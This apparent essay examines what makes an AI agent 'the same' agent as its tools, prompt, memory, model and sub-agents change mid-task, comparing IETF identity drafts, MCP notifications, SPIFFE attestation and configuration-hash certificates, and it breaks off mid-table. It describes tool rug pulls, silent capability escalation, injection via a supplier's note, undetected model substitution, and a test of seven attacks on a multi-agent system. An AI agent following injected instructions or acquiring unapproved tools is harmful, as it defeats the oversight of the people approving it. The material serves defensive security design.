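# What counts as the same AI agent when its configuration changes during a task

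## What can change in an agent during a task

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output through tools until a task ends. The tools might search a database, send an email or move money. The agent often uses them in systems that other people run, so a mail provider, a bank or a company's finance department has to decide whether to give it access, and on what terms.

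A service usually approves an agent at the start of a task. An ordinary program then changes little until somebody installs an update, but an agent can gain a tool, take in new instructions, write to its own memory, start other agents and switch to a different model, all within one task. The service then has to work out whether it is still dealing with the agent it approved. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, say it is unclear how much an agent can change, and in what way, before it stops being the same agent.

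### The parts of an agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic loop. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

A user, or another program, sends the agent a request. The agent passes the request to the language model together with its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns output that selects a tool, and the agent calls that tool and can include the result in its next call to the model. This loop repeats until the model's output or the agent's own logic ends it. On this account, the agent is the program that runs the loop and calls the model, which is often hosted on another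 company's machines.

Perrier and Bennett point out that the model keeps no state between calls. Each call starts from the model's fixed parameters and the text sent with it. A provider can therefore swap models between calls without stopping the loop, and the new model continues a task it did not begin. Some agents routinely send single steps to a fallback or auxiliary model. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another IETF draft, expressly allows this. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, is just as easy to change. The agent sends it with every call, so an edit can take effect at the next one.

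A tool has a function and a plain-language description that the model reads when choosing which tool to use. Either can change without the other. Permissions determine which tool calls will succeed, and an administrator can widen or narrow them at any time. The model, tools and permissions make up the agent's capability set, which determines what actions are possible.

Memory is a store of notes that the agent writes at one step and recalls at a later one, perhaps days later. The agent changes its memory by itself during normal work, and a note may repeat text from an outsider's email. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. An agent's configuration consists of its capability set, system prompt, memory and sub-agents, which together are everything that shapes its conduct apart from the task input.

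The runtime context is the text the model is working from at a given moment: instructions, conversation, tool results and recalled memory. It grows with every step, and because models accept a limited amount of text, long-running agents often replace the older part with a summary. A platform can also restart an agent or move it to another host machine during the task.

### How a tool server announces a changed tool list

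Many agents connect to external tools instead of containing them, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for these connections. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they announced a new version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The tools sit on a tool server. The client, the part of the agent that connects to the server, requests the tool list and receives each tool's name, its inputs and, usually, a description. The Model Context Protocol allows this list to change over time. Someone posting in *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, gave some ordinary reasons for such changes. A server may show one tool that lists what is available and add the rest on request, which saves room in the model's context. It may offer only a login tool until the user has logged in, or detect the type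 of project and add tools to suit it. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the list may no longer vary between connections. It may still depend on the permissions sent with a request, so logging in can still add tools.

To hear about changes, the client has to subscribe. The procedure is in the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026):

1. The client opens a long-lived stream and names the kinds of notice it wants, changes to the tool list among them.
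2. The server's first message on the stream acknowledges the request and lists the kinds of notice it has agreed to send. It must not send any kind that the client did not ask for.
3. When the tools change, the server sends a notice down the stream.
4. The client can then fetch the list again and see what is different.

The notice contains no details of what changed. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation for TypeScript programmers, a server registers a reporting tool, rewrites the tool's description to cover emailing the report as well as running it, and then disables the tool. The server sends the same notice at each step. The client has to compare the old list with the new one to distinguish a new payment tool from a reworded sentence.

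A client can fail to pick up a change in several ways. Under the rules, a server that has declared the feature "SHOULD" send notices, which in standards language is strong advice but not an obligation. Each tool list now comes with a time, in milliseconds, for which the client may treat its stored copy as fresh. The July revision also removed the redelivery of messages after a broken connection, so a notice lost that way is not sent again. Some clients receive the notice and do nothing, which was the complaint on the Cursor forum.

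Even when everything works, only the client receives the notice. It doesn't go to the bank that approved the agent an hour earlier or to the person the agent works for. The notice also covers only the definitions in the list, so if a server's owner changes the code behind a tool but not its definition, the list won't show the change.

### An invoice agent, 09:00 to 09:40

An accounts manager at an imaginary company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent starts at 09:00 with model M1, version 12 of its system prompt, a tool that reads the ledger and a tool that sends email. Six things happen over the next forty minutes.

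1. The server behind the email tool rewrites the tool's description. The tool sends email exactly as before, but the model now reads different words about when and how to use it.
2. The agent connects to a payment tool. Until now it could read and write about money but could not move any.
3. A supplier's note arrives with new bank details, and the agent stores it in memory.
4. The context has grown long, and the agent replaces the older part with a summary.
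5. The agent starts a sub-agent to check the supplier.
6. The model's provider replaces M1 with a different model under the same name.

At 09:40 the agent pays an invoice into the wrong account.

The supplier's note is the first thing to suspect, since false bank details are an old fraud, but the agent could not have sent the money without the payment tool. The summary may have left out an instruction to confirm new details by telephone. The sub-agent may have confirmed that the supplier exists without checking the account number. Perhaps the old M1 would have questioned a note that its replacement accepted. The new description of the email tool may also have discouraged the model from writing to the supplier to ask. An investigator would need a record of all six changes to tell these explanations apart.

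The changes also differ in what they alter. Changes 2 and 6 alter the capability set. Change 1 is harder to classify, because the agent can do exactly what it could before but may act differently. Change 3 alters the configuration through memory, and change 5 through a sub-agent. Change 4 does not alter the configuration, but it determines what information the model can still use.

Change 6 can go unnoticed. Under McGuinness's draft, a signed description of the agent may include the name of its main model and, optionally, a version. If the main model changes, the agent needs a new description before it can obtain further permissions. This works when the issuer of the description knows about the change. If a provider puts a new model behind an old name, the old description may still look correct.

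### Identifiers, credentials and tokens

An identifier is a name that refers to one agent within some domain, such as a company's network. Kasselman and colleagues propose an identifier much like a web address, unique within its domain and stable for as long as the identity lasts. Anybody can copy a name, so the agent also needs a credential, which is a signed statement, usually tied to a secret key, that lets it prove it holds the identifier. Authentication means checking that proof. Authorisation is the separate decision about what the agent may do, so a bank can be certain that it is dealing with the invoice agent and still refuse the payment.

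The underlying cryptography uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. Changing one character of prompt version 12 changes its hash, so two people can check that they hold the same prompt by comparing hashes. A signer creates a digital signature for a message using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but not whether the message is true.

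A token is a short signed message that the agent presents with a request to show identity or permission. Most people have used tokens without seeing one. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of letting an application into one's calendar without handing over the password. OAuth, a standard nearly two decades old, typically handles this. When an agent uses OAuth on someone's behalf, the token typically contains identifiers for the agent and the user, and a statement of what the agent may do. Flanagan reports that the IETF's OAuth group spent part of September 2026 considering whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold once software agents act with less direct human involvement.

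Revoking a credential or permission means making it invalid before it would expire. Kasselman and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials, which reduce the need for revocation. But expiry does not always take effect everywhere at once. The Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python programmers warns that the software does not re-check a subscriber's access at each event in a stream of notifications, so if a token expires while the stream is open, the server's developer has to arrange for the connection to close.

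Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a malicious text could trick the model into giving them away. The invoice agent's keys therefore belong to the program that runs the loop. None of the six changes has to affect those keys, so the program can prove that it holds its identifier at 09:40 just as it could at 09:00.

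### One and the same, or exactly alike

The word "same" can mean "exactly alike" or "one and the same". Suppose the company starts two invoice agents at 09:00 from the same software, both with M1 and prompt version 12. They are exactly alike, but they are still two agents, so if one pays the wrong account, the other has not. The agent at 09:00 and the agent at 09:40, however, may well be one and the same, a single program running throughout, even though they are no longer alike in tools, memory or model.

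Identical configurations have the same hash, so a hash can confirm that two copies match but can't identify which one paid. An identifier unique to each copy can do that, but it doesn't show what has happened to the copy since 09:00. Much of the trouble with agent identity comes from using one mechanism both to compare configurations and to tell copies apart.

### Software, instance and principal

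"The invoice agent" can mean the software the company bought or the copy that started at 09:00. The copy is an instance. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the company, acting through its accounts manager.

McGuinness explains in *client instances are actors not new clients* that a software application registers with OAuth once and typically keeps its identifier for years, while its instances start and stop. An instance may be a copy that started 90 seconds ago on a particular machine, an app on one person's laptop, or a sub-agent with its own keys. An agent platform may run many instances under one registered identifier, and the services that receive its tokens see only that identifier.

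McGuinness illustrates the problem with an invented breach. At 14:32 an instance of a vendor's planning agent, acting for a user called Alice, reads 80,000 customer records and sends them outside the company. Every check passes because the token is valid, Alice approved that kind of access and the key matches. The log records the software and the user, but does not show which of the vendor's thousands of instances made the call. The call might have come from a session that Alice had authorised, or from a background sub-agent that picked up a stored token. The security team also cannot tell whether stopping one instance would be enough, or whether it must shut off the product for every customer.

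*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an author at Anthropic, similarly gives each agent an identifier that never passes to another agent on platforms that host many instances per customer.

The boundary between one instance and the next is less settled than this may suggest. In the essay, McGuinness says that a user's session is not an instance, because it only links a user to a running program. In the draft, an instance can be "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime". If the invoice agent's machine had failed at 09:20 and the platform had restarted the agent elsewhere, the same task execution would have continued in a new running program.

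### Why identify an agent at all

Participants at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, repeatedly discussed how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026) left the meeting asking first why anyone wants to identify them, and takes up that question in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, published on 1 December. The reasons Flanagan gives differ widely, as the example of the wrong payment shows.

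Deciding who is liable for a loss requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. For the payment at 09:40, that means knowing about the instance, the sub-agent, the accounts manager's instructions and, very probably, the history of changes 1 to 6. The bank's security staff, by contrast, need to know before the money moves whether the request is genuine and whether this agent is allowed to make it. They may never need to know how the agent came to hold the supplier's note.

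Service design requires far less identification. A supplier that wants to offer its price list in a form that suits agents has to know that a visitor is an agent, but not which one. Flanagan adds a commercial motive, since agents that compare prices and buy without seeing an advertisement are a problem for some businesses. Flanagan concludes that for some of these purposes a service may not need to identify the agent at all. Identifying agents can also expose the people who use them, which is another reason to avoid it where it isn't needed.

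Flanagan also reports that a joint session of two IETF groups discussed how loosely OAuth's identifiers have distinguished between software and its instances, and asks what the service at the other end needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent. Knowing which software is calling reveals little about whether it should have access, and a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who gave it that authority. This argument rests on cases, without measurements, but the cases are hard to dismiss. If a bank, a court and a supplier's website need different facts, then "is it still the same agent?" may not have one answer for all of them.

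### Five views

There are five main views of what makes the agent at 09:40 the same agent as at 09:00. Under the identifier view, it is the same agent as long as it holds the identifier that an authority issued to it. Under the configuration view, its model, prompt, tools and other parts must match those the approver agreed to. The third view uses remote attestation, a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software and settings it is running. Under this view, the agent is the same while that attested state stays the same. Under the behavioural view, it is the same if it still acts as it did, whatever has happened to its parts. Under the delegation view, it is the same while it acts under the same grant of limited authority from its principal.

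## First view: the same issued identifier

On the first view, an agent remains the same agent as long as its issuer keeps it under one identifier, even if its model, prompt or tools change. Similarly, a company can replace its directors, move office and change its line of business and still keep its number in the companies register.

The best argument for this view comes from record-keeping. If each of the six changes in the invoice example had brought a new identifier, the agent would have had seven by 09:40. The bank's rule allowing the invoice agent to pay suppliers would have stopped matching at the first change, when somebody reworded the description of an email tool. The log would hold a few minutes of activity under each identifier, and an investigator would need another label to link all seven, which would then do the identifier's job. Even saying "the agent gained a payment tool"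 means referring to something that existed before and after the change, so the people who worry most about changes have a reason to want a name that stays the same.

Kasselman and colleagues make the practical case that authorisation decisions, delegation and audit records all rely on a stable identifier. Kasselman made a related point at an IETF working group meeting in June, according to the minutes (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026): AI is software, so nobody has to start from scratch. Companies already issue identifiers to ordinary programs and keep them through updates.

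### From a running program to a name

Kasselman and colleagues base much of their proposal on SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which they describe as widely deployed and mature. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads, meaning any running software that needs to prove its identity to other software. A SPIFFE identifier consists of the name of a trust domain followed by a path. One authority issues all the identifiers within a trust domain. The invoice agent's path might be finance/invoice-agent.

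A program called SPIRE issues the credentials. It has a central server, which keeps a register of workloads, and a helper that runs on every machine. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure on Amazon's cloud:

1. An administrator registers the workload. The entry pairs an identifier with a set of properties, called selectors, that a process must have in order to receive it.
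2. The helper starts on a machine and proves to the server which machine that is. It hands over an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid.
3. The server gives the helper a credential of its own and sends it the register entries that apply to that machine.
4. The helper obtains signed credentials for those entries and stores them before any workload has asked for one.
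5. The workload asks the helper for its credential. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling and collects facts about that process.
6. The helper compares the facts with the selectors and hands over the credential that matches.

The workload presents no password at step 5, and SPIFFE does not allow one to be required. Otherwise, the workload would need a secret before it could obtain its first one. The evidence comes from outside the workload, with Amazon confirming the machine's identity and the operating system supplying facts about the process. On other platforms, a key in a security chip or a single-use joining code can replace Amazon's document.

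For the invoice agent, the process that asks is the program that runs the loop, not the language model.

### What the check reads

An identifier obtained this way can show only what the selectors test. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists the checks that come with the software:

| System that runs the process | Facts the check can read |
|---|---|
| Unix | User ID, group ID |
| systemd, which starts services on Linux | Name of the service, location of the file that defines it |
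| Docker, which runs programs packed with their files as "images" | Image ID, labels |
| Kubernetes, which runs such packages across many machines | Namespace (a named section of the system), service account (the account a program runs under) |
| Slurm, which schedules computing jobs | Job information |

Commercial products can read somewhat more. SPIRL's product, for example, can read the image's name and ID, the service account, and the labels and annotations that operators attach, according to its *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* documentation. It can also verify a signature on the image, according to SPIRL's *Workload Attestation Methods*. With all of these features enabled, the company could establish that its invoice agent runs from an image that its own engineers built and signed.

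The lists describe how a machine launched a program and contain no prompt, memory, tool list or model name. A prompt can affect them indirectly if the engineers pack it into the image. Version 13 would then mean a new image with a new ID, and the new process would not match a selector that required the old ID. But if the agent fetches its prompt from a database, or an operator edits the prompt between two calls, the image doesn't change.

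Selectors also describe a kind of process, so several processes can match them. If the company starts two invoice agents from one image under one service account, both match the same entry and receive the same identifier. The working group's *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) also allows for this, defining a workload as software executing for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". A bank that logs only the identifier can't tell which copy paid the wrong account, the same difficulty as in McGuinness's invented breach. The company could avoid this by running each copy under its own service account.

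Sharing an identifier is useful when a machine fails. If the invoice agent's machine fails at 09:20 and the platform restarts the agent on another, the new process has the same image and service account. It therefore receives the same identifier, provided that the register covers the second machine, and the bank's rule and logs continue to work as before.

### What happens at renewal

SPIRE's credentials last one hour by default, and operators can set a different period for each identity. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, which hosts the project, explains that credentials expire so that a thief can't keep using a stolen key. By default the helper replaces a certificate halfway through its life, so one issued at 09:00 for an hour would be replaced at about 09:30. SPIFFE advises workloads to keep their connection to the helper open so that it can send them new certificates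 as they become available.

The CNCF assessment describes this as delivery based on "continuous assessment" of the workload and its environment. For certificates, that seems to me to overstate what happens to the process itself.

The helper checks the process when the workload calls, and later certificates arrive over the open connection without a new call. The helper also contacts the server every five seconds by default, so an administrator's edit to the register takes effect quickly. A change inside the running program triggers nothing. Tokens, by contrast, must be requested by the workload each time, and the helper checks the process at each request, but it still reads the same facts.

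### Agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues apply these mechanisms to AI agents because they consider agents to be workloads. They call their model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaces it.

Under the July text, an agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. Its credential must have an explicit expiry time. The authors reject the fixed API keys that many programs still use, because anyone who obtains one can use it and it does not identify who is using it.

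Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer evaluates signals about the agent, its software and its surroundings, a step called posture assessment. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, how long the credential lasts, which attributes it contains and even which identifier goes into it. Possible signals include software integrity, where the workload runs, an operator's assurances, hardware evidence and "configuration state". One signal may be enough when the risk is low, but riskier deployments may need several.

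The draft requires no particular method, so one company could check every prompt and tool before each renewal while another checked only the service account, and both could comply. The bank would receive a valid credential from each. It could learn how the checks differed only if the issuers included the results, which the draft permits, or if it asked them what they check.

The stability rule leaves a similar gap. It requires the identifier to remain stable "for the lifetime of the workload identity" but does not specify when that lifetime ends. Issuers could therefore differ on whether a new model begins a new identity.

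Some participants questioned the premise before the group adopted the draft. In June one of the chairs asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload. According to the IETF notes on the July session, one participant opposed the work at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads, giving the example of an agent that has only a client identifier and a secret. Most speakers supported the work. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, makes the case that the standards exist and work at enormous scale, but that the field lacks a way to assemble them.

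That is persuasive for an agent that runs as its own process on a company's servers, but less so for a platform that runs hundreds of agents inside one program, where the operating system has only one process to report. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also addresses the problem and aims to give agents independent identities under the same group's standards. At NIST, the US government's standards institute, Booth (2026) continued a series of posts on agent identity in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

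### An identifier without meaning

Carleton starts from hosted platforms, whose customers create agents for a chat channel, a code repository or a pipeline. An agent may last for weeks or months. The person who creates it usually isn't authorized to issue credentials at the services it will use, so in practice all the agents of one installation share a single credential, and a service can't attribute an action to a particular agent.

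In the August draft, an agent's identity has three parts: the issuer, the identifier, and claims, which are statements inside a signed message. The identifier is opaque, meaning that only the platform that created it can interpret it. It is never reassigned to another agent, and it stays the same when someone renames the agent. Everything else goes into the claims. Carleton's example is a "Support Triage Agent" whose claims give that display name and the agent's place in the organisation, its group, its role and the channel it works in. The signed message expires after five minutes, so the platform has frequent chances to restate the claims.

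This separates two things that a path like finance/invoice-agent combines. If the invoice agent moved to purchasing, the company would have to either keep a misleading path or change it and break every rule that used it. A service might also grant access to everything under "finance", including agents that nobody there had considered. Carleton forbids services to look for patterns in the identifier. A rule about one agent must match the complete identifier. For broader rules, each service decides which permissions to grant for which claims.

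A customer's administrator approves the platform's issuer once. After that, the server that issues access tokens must accept an identifier that is new to it, as long as the approved issuer has signed for it. New agents need no separate registration, which makes the scheme practical but leaves the service dependent on the platform for all its information about them.

The draft is exploratory, and most of its sections are placeholders. Carleton states that it does not describe a committed design or represent the position of Carleton's employer, Anthropic. Checks on the running software are out of scope.

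Even so, it is probably the most defensible form of the first view, because it doesn't assume that an unchanged name means an unchanged agent. Carleton defines an agent as a hosted workload with its own identifier, context and configuration, so an agent has a configuration and can exchange it for another. The proposed standard claims do not include the model, prompt or tools. A platform could add them under its own names, and McGuinness's draft already provides for the main model's name in a signed description. The bank would then learn of a change from the next message, if the platform knew about it and included it.

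### Six changes under one name

At 09:40 the bank verifies the invoice agent's credential and finds nothing wrong. On the first view, the agent is still the same one, even if something else about it is wrong.

Nearly all of the changes were outside the scope of SPIRE's built-in checks. The new description of the email tool came from another server, and the payment tool came through a connection opened by the running program. The supplier's note went into a memory store, the summary went into the text given to the model, and the provider replaced M1 on its own machines. The agent's process kept the same user ID, image and service account throughout, so the renewal at 09:30 would have gone through normally.

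The sub-agent could have had its own identifier if it ran as a separate process under its own service account. But a speaker at the July meeting described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them. According to the IETF notes, every request then looks to the receiving service as if it came from the parent. In that case, none of the six changes would show up in the identifier.

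The identifier becomes useful again afterwards. If the bank, the tool servers and the platform each logged what they did under the same name, an investigator can join their records into one history. That history will still lack any events that nobody recorded. Kasselman and colleagues address this with a separate requirement that operators monitor agents closely enough to reconstruct their behaviour and authorisation later.

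A more basic objection is that the issuer decides which program gets a name. An administrator could edit the register to assign finance/invoice-agent to an unrelated program from another vendor. SPIRE would issue the credential to that program, and the bank's rule would still match. Read literally, the first view implies that the new program is the same agent as the old one, which is hard to accept.

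A defender of this view can adopt Carleton's rule that a platform must never reassign an identifier. But to follow the rule, the platform has to know when it is dealing with a different agent, and it can't learn that from identifiers it issues itself. The companies register can rely on company law to settle what counts as the same company, but an issuer of agent identifiers needs another test, such as a common configuration or an unbroken task, or else must simply decide.

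### Adding configuration to the check

Someone who holds the first view can account for the six changes by making the check cover more of the agent's configuration. The AIMS list of signals already includes "configuration state". SPIRE lets operators write their own checks, and SPIRL lets them delegate the check to an outside service. The company could store hashes of the approved prompt and tool list, along with the name of the approved model, and compare them with the agent's current ones before each renewal. An agent with an unexpected payment tool would then be denied its next credential or given one with fewer permissions.

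This would catch some of the changes, though it could be too late. Suppose the agent connected to the payment tool at 09:10. A check at 09:30 could refuse the renewal, but the certificate from 09:00 would stay valid until 10:00 unless somebody revoked it, and the wrong payment went out at 09:40. The check would also have to run again at renewal, but SPIRE's process check doesn't do that for certificates on an open connection.

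It would also need a new source of facts. An operating system can report a process's user ID, but it has no record of which prompt the program sent to a model. The platform or the agent's own program would have to report that, so the check would partly depend on the software it was meant to examine. If the provider has put a different model behind the name M1, both the platform and the program may fail to detect the change.

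The invoice agent writes to its memory as part of its work, so a check that required unchanged memory would stop it after the first supplier's note. The company therefore has to choose which parts of the configuration must stay fixed and which may vary, and describe the approved configuration precisely enough for a program to compare. The identifier still names the agent, but the agent can keep using it only while the fixed parts match the approved configuration.

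## Second view: the same configuration

On the second view, an agent's identity is its configuration. If its model, prompt or tools differ from the ones the approver agreed to, it is a different agent, even if it has the same name. Checking the configuration before each renewal does not amount to this view, because the agent's identity is still its issued name.

The best argument for this view is that an approval covers only what the approver could assess. Before the bank agreed at 09:00 to deal with the invoice agent, somebody presumably checked that it could read a ledger and send email. That person can't have weighed the risks of an agent that pays suppliers, because the agent couldn't pay anyone yet. If the approval stays in force after the agent gets the payment tool, the bank is relying on a judgement that nobody made. A hash of the configuration prevents this without anyone having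 to predict which changes will matter. The bank can also compare the hashes itself instead of waiting for the company to notice a change and report it.

Companies already check parts of agents in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check the signature on a skill, which is a package of instructions and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The user runs a program that checks the skill's folder against a signature file, with NVIDIA's certificate as the starting point of trust. To allow extra, unsigned files in the folder, the user has to set an option.

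Others would extend the check to the whole agent. *Erik P independent response*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes the rule "no credential, no action" for high-impact actions. The credential depends on a fingerprint of the approved model, the program around it, the tool list and the deployment settings. Any change to these ends the authorisation.

### Silent capability escalation

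Supporters of the second view worry most about silent capability escalation, in which an agent gains a new power after approval while its credentials stay valid. In the invoice example, this happens when the agent connects to the payment tool at 09:10, without anyone stealing or forging anything.

A tool can also change after approval. The owner of a tool server might offer a harmless tool, wait until customers have approved it, and then replace its definition or code. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The tool keeps its name, so customers can't detect the change by checking a list of approved names.

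The capability-bound certificate tries to address both problems in detail. Its designers start by distinguishing tool definitions from conversation. The language model receives both as text in its context, but they differ for the program that runs the loop, because a new tool definition makes new actions possible, while a new line of conversation can only affect which available actions the model selects. The designers conclude that a change of capabilities needs fresh authorisation and that ordinary changes of context need good records.

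They derive three requirements from this. Capability integrity means the agent's tools and model stay as the issuer certified them. Behavioural verifiability means an outsider can check whether the declared model produced a given output, for example by rerunning the model on the same input. Interaction auditability means the parties keep a record of their exchanges that nobody can secretly alter. The certificate serves the first requirement.

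### What the certificate contains

The issuer signs a statement that includes the agent's public key, its model, hashes of its tools, the limits on what it may do and delegate, a commitment about how reproducible its outputs are, and the certificate's validity period. These fields do not include the system prompt or the memory.

The tools go into a manifest. For each tool, the manifest gives a name, a version, a hash of the code and the permissions. Software sorts the entries and writes them in one fixed format, so that the same tools in a different order give the same result. It then computes a single hash of the whole manifest with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

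H(t) = SHA-256(canonical(S(t)))

Here S(t) is the agent's set of tools at time t, and canonical(S(t)) is that set sorted and written in a fixed format. The agent gets access at time t only if H(t) equals the hash in its certificate. To bypass this check, an attacker would have to find a different tool list with the same hash, which is computationally infeasible, or obtain a new certificate, which requires the issuer's private key.

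At 09:00 the invoice agent's manifest lists the ledger tool and the email tool. When the agent adds the payment tool, the manifest's hash changes and no longer matches the certificate. The rule then denies all access, so the agent can't even read the ledger until the issuer signs a new certificate. This is harsh, but tools can be more dangerous together than apart, and the issuer has not yet considered this combination. Storing the supplier's note doesn't change the hash, because the manifest doesn't include memory, though whether it should is disputed.

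### From a request to a decision

The designers built a demonstration in which the agent's tool calls pass through a proxy, a separate program that stands between the agent and the Model Context Protocol's tool servers. In outline, a call goes through these steps:

1. The proxy reads the request.
2. It verifies the signature on the agent's certificate, then the signature on the certificate of whoever issued that one, and so on up to a trusted root such as the company. At each link, the limits in the lower certificate must be no looser than those in the one above. If they are looser, the proxy rejects the request.
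3. It compares the hash of the current manifest with the certified hash.
4. It checks a token that belongs to this particular agent.

The proxy then adds the call to the record. The 32-byte comparison at step 3 takes almost no time. Verifying the certificates takes about 97 microseconds. This time depends on the length of the chain, at roughly 33 microseconds per signature, so two signatures take 66 microseconds and five take 164. Computing a fresh manifest hash takes about 5 microseconds for ten tools and 52 for a hundred. The designers measured the basic operations on an Apple M2 computer. They estimate that a call takes 0.62 milliseconds in total, most of it spent on the record, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical tool call.

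Speed, then, is no objection to checking the configuration at every request instead of only at renewal.

### Proving part of the list

A company may not want every service to see its agent's full tool list, which could reveal its suppliers, its software and possible points of attack. The designers therefore offer a second version of the certificate that adds selective disclosure, so the agent can reveal some fields and prove facts about the others without showing them.

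The issuer signs each field as a separate entry, using a signature scheme called BBS+. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the other party that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The proof shows that a trusted issuer signed the whole set, that the revealed entries belong to it, and that the hidden entries meet a stated condition. The bank could learn that the invoice agent has a certified payment tool and that its model is one of two the bank accepts, and nothing else about the agent. The proof also shows that the current manifest hash matches the certified one, so adding a tool still invalidates the proof.

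Producing such a proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds. Verifying it takes 13.8 milliseconds, around 142 times as long as the basic check. Verifying a certificate of this kind with every field revealed takes 12.3 milliseconds, so most of the extra time comes from the signature scheme rather than from hiding the fields. The designers recommend the basic version for routine use within one organisation.

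Another drawback of selective disclosure is that the bank has to trust the issuer to have judged the tools the bank can't see. This removes part of the second view's appeal, which was that the bank could check for itself.

### The designers' tests

The designers tested the scheme by running seven attacks against a research assistant they had built from five agents that called Anthropic's Claude models. Checks on the certificates caught five of the attacks: an agent used a tool missing from its manifest, a malicious version replaced a certified tool, an agent ran a different model from the certified one, a sub-agent had no valid chain of certificates, and a chain grew longer than its limits allowed. Catching the other two required the record and a rerun of the model. OAuth alone, which does not examine tools or models, caught none of the seven.

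The designers also ran the system 90 times without an attack, for a total of 630 tool calls, and saw no false alarms. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.3% of runs would produce one. The checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

This is decent evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against attackers, because the designers chose the attacks with their own requirements in mind. They also ran nine attacks as automated unit tests, which they say check the algorithm and do not measure resistance to real-world attackers. The tools presumably stayed the same throughout the clean runs. If so, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how often a routine update would stop a working agent, which is the main practical worry about the second view.

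In one of the tests, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 and the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the names did not match. But comparing names would miss the new model behind the old name M1 in the invoice example. The designers list model substitution among the attacks that certificates and records cannot catch without replaying the model.

### Agentic JWT: adding the prompt

The capability-bound certificate leaves out the prompt, though a new prompt can greatly change an agent's behavior. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) includes the prompt by tying a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common type of token in OAuth systems, to a checksum (hash) of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration. For each tool, the checksum covers the name, inputs and plain-language description.

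The June version of *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) defines the checksum as the agent's "cryptographic identity". The company first registers the agent's checksum with an authorisation server. When the agent wants to call a service, a small library inside its program, known as a shim, computes the current checksum and asks the server for a token. The server looks up the agent's identifier and compares the current checksum with the registered one. If they differ, it returns an error. Otherwise, it issues a token that should last about 300 seconds, so a payment tool added just after the token is issued could go unnoticed for up to five minutes.

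Hashing a prompt is harder than hashing a tool list. Most useful prompts have blanks that the program fills at run time with a user's words or a tool's output, so the finished text differs almost every time. Goswami hashes the template and applies rules to what may go in the blanks. But prompt injection also happens in these blanks, when an outsider's text contains instructions that the model follows. The supplier's note with the false bank details would arrive this way. Goswami concedes that legitimate text and an injection are difficult to tell apart, and that the method for doing so still needs testing across real situations.

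Goswami also built a prototype, a set of four agents that find and patch vulnerable software, and tested the same threats first against ordinary OAuth tokens and then against the new ones. Goswami reports that the prototype blocked every threat request but leaves the full results to a later publication, so it is too early to give that result much weight.

When the prototype computes its checksums could matter more. The library computes them when the agents start, and at run time it looks up the calling agent's checksum using a fixed point in the program, such as a class or function. Elsewhere the paper describes recomputing the checksum for each token. If the library reused the start-up checksum, it would never reflect the payment tool.

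### Binding Agent ID: committing to the program

In both schemes so far, software reports which configuration is present. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls for proof that the registered program is the one that actually ran. It uses a commitment to the program's code, such as a hash, as the agent's identifier, and compares this identifier to a person's biometric features.

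The owner first registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The agent runs its program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that records each step of the run and uses the record to produce a short proof that the committed program, given certain inputs, produced a certain output. Another agent or a service can verify the proof without seeing the program or its private inputs. The owner must also pass a biometric check before the agent acts, so the scheme ties the agent to a person as well as to its code.

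The proof is stronger evidence than a hash that the agent computes about itself, but producing it can be slow. The designers of the capability-bound certificate put the time at about 120 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model and about 10 milliseconds to verify the proof.

They also point out a gap that matters more for the invoice agent. When an agent finds a new tool on an outside server, the agent's program and the commitment to that program stay the same. Lin and colleagues compare the agent's local configuration with the registered version, which should reveal a tool that somebody wrote into that configuration. The comparison would probably not reveal a payment tool that the agent acquired through a connection during the task.

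### Which of the six changes break the match

| Change to the invoice agent | Capability-bound certificate | Goswami: checksum | Lin and colleagues: program commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New description of the email tool | Only if the tool's version or other hashed details change too | Yes | No |
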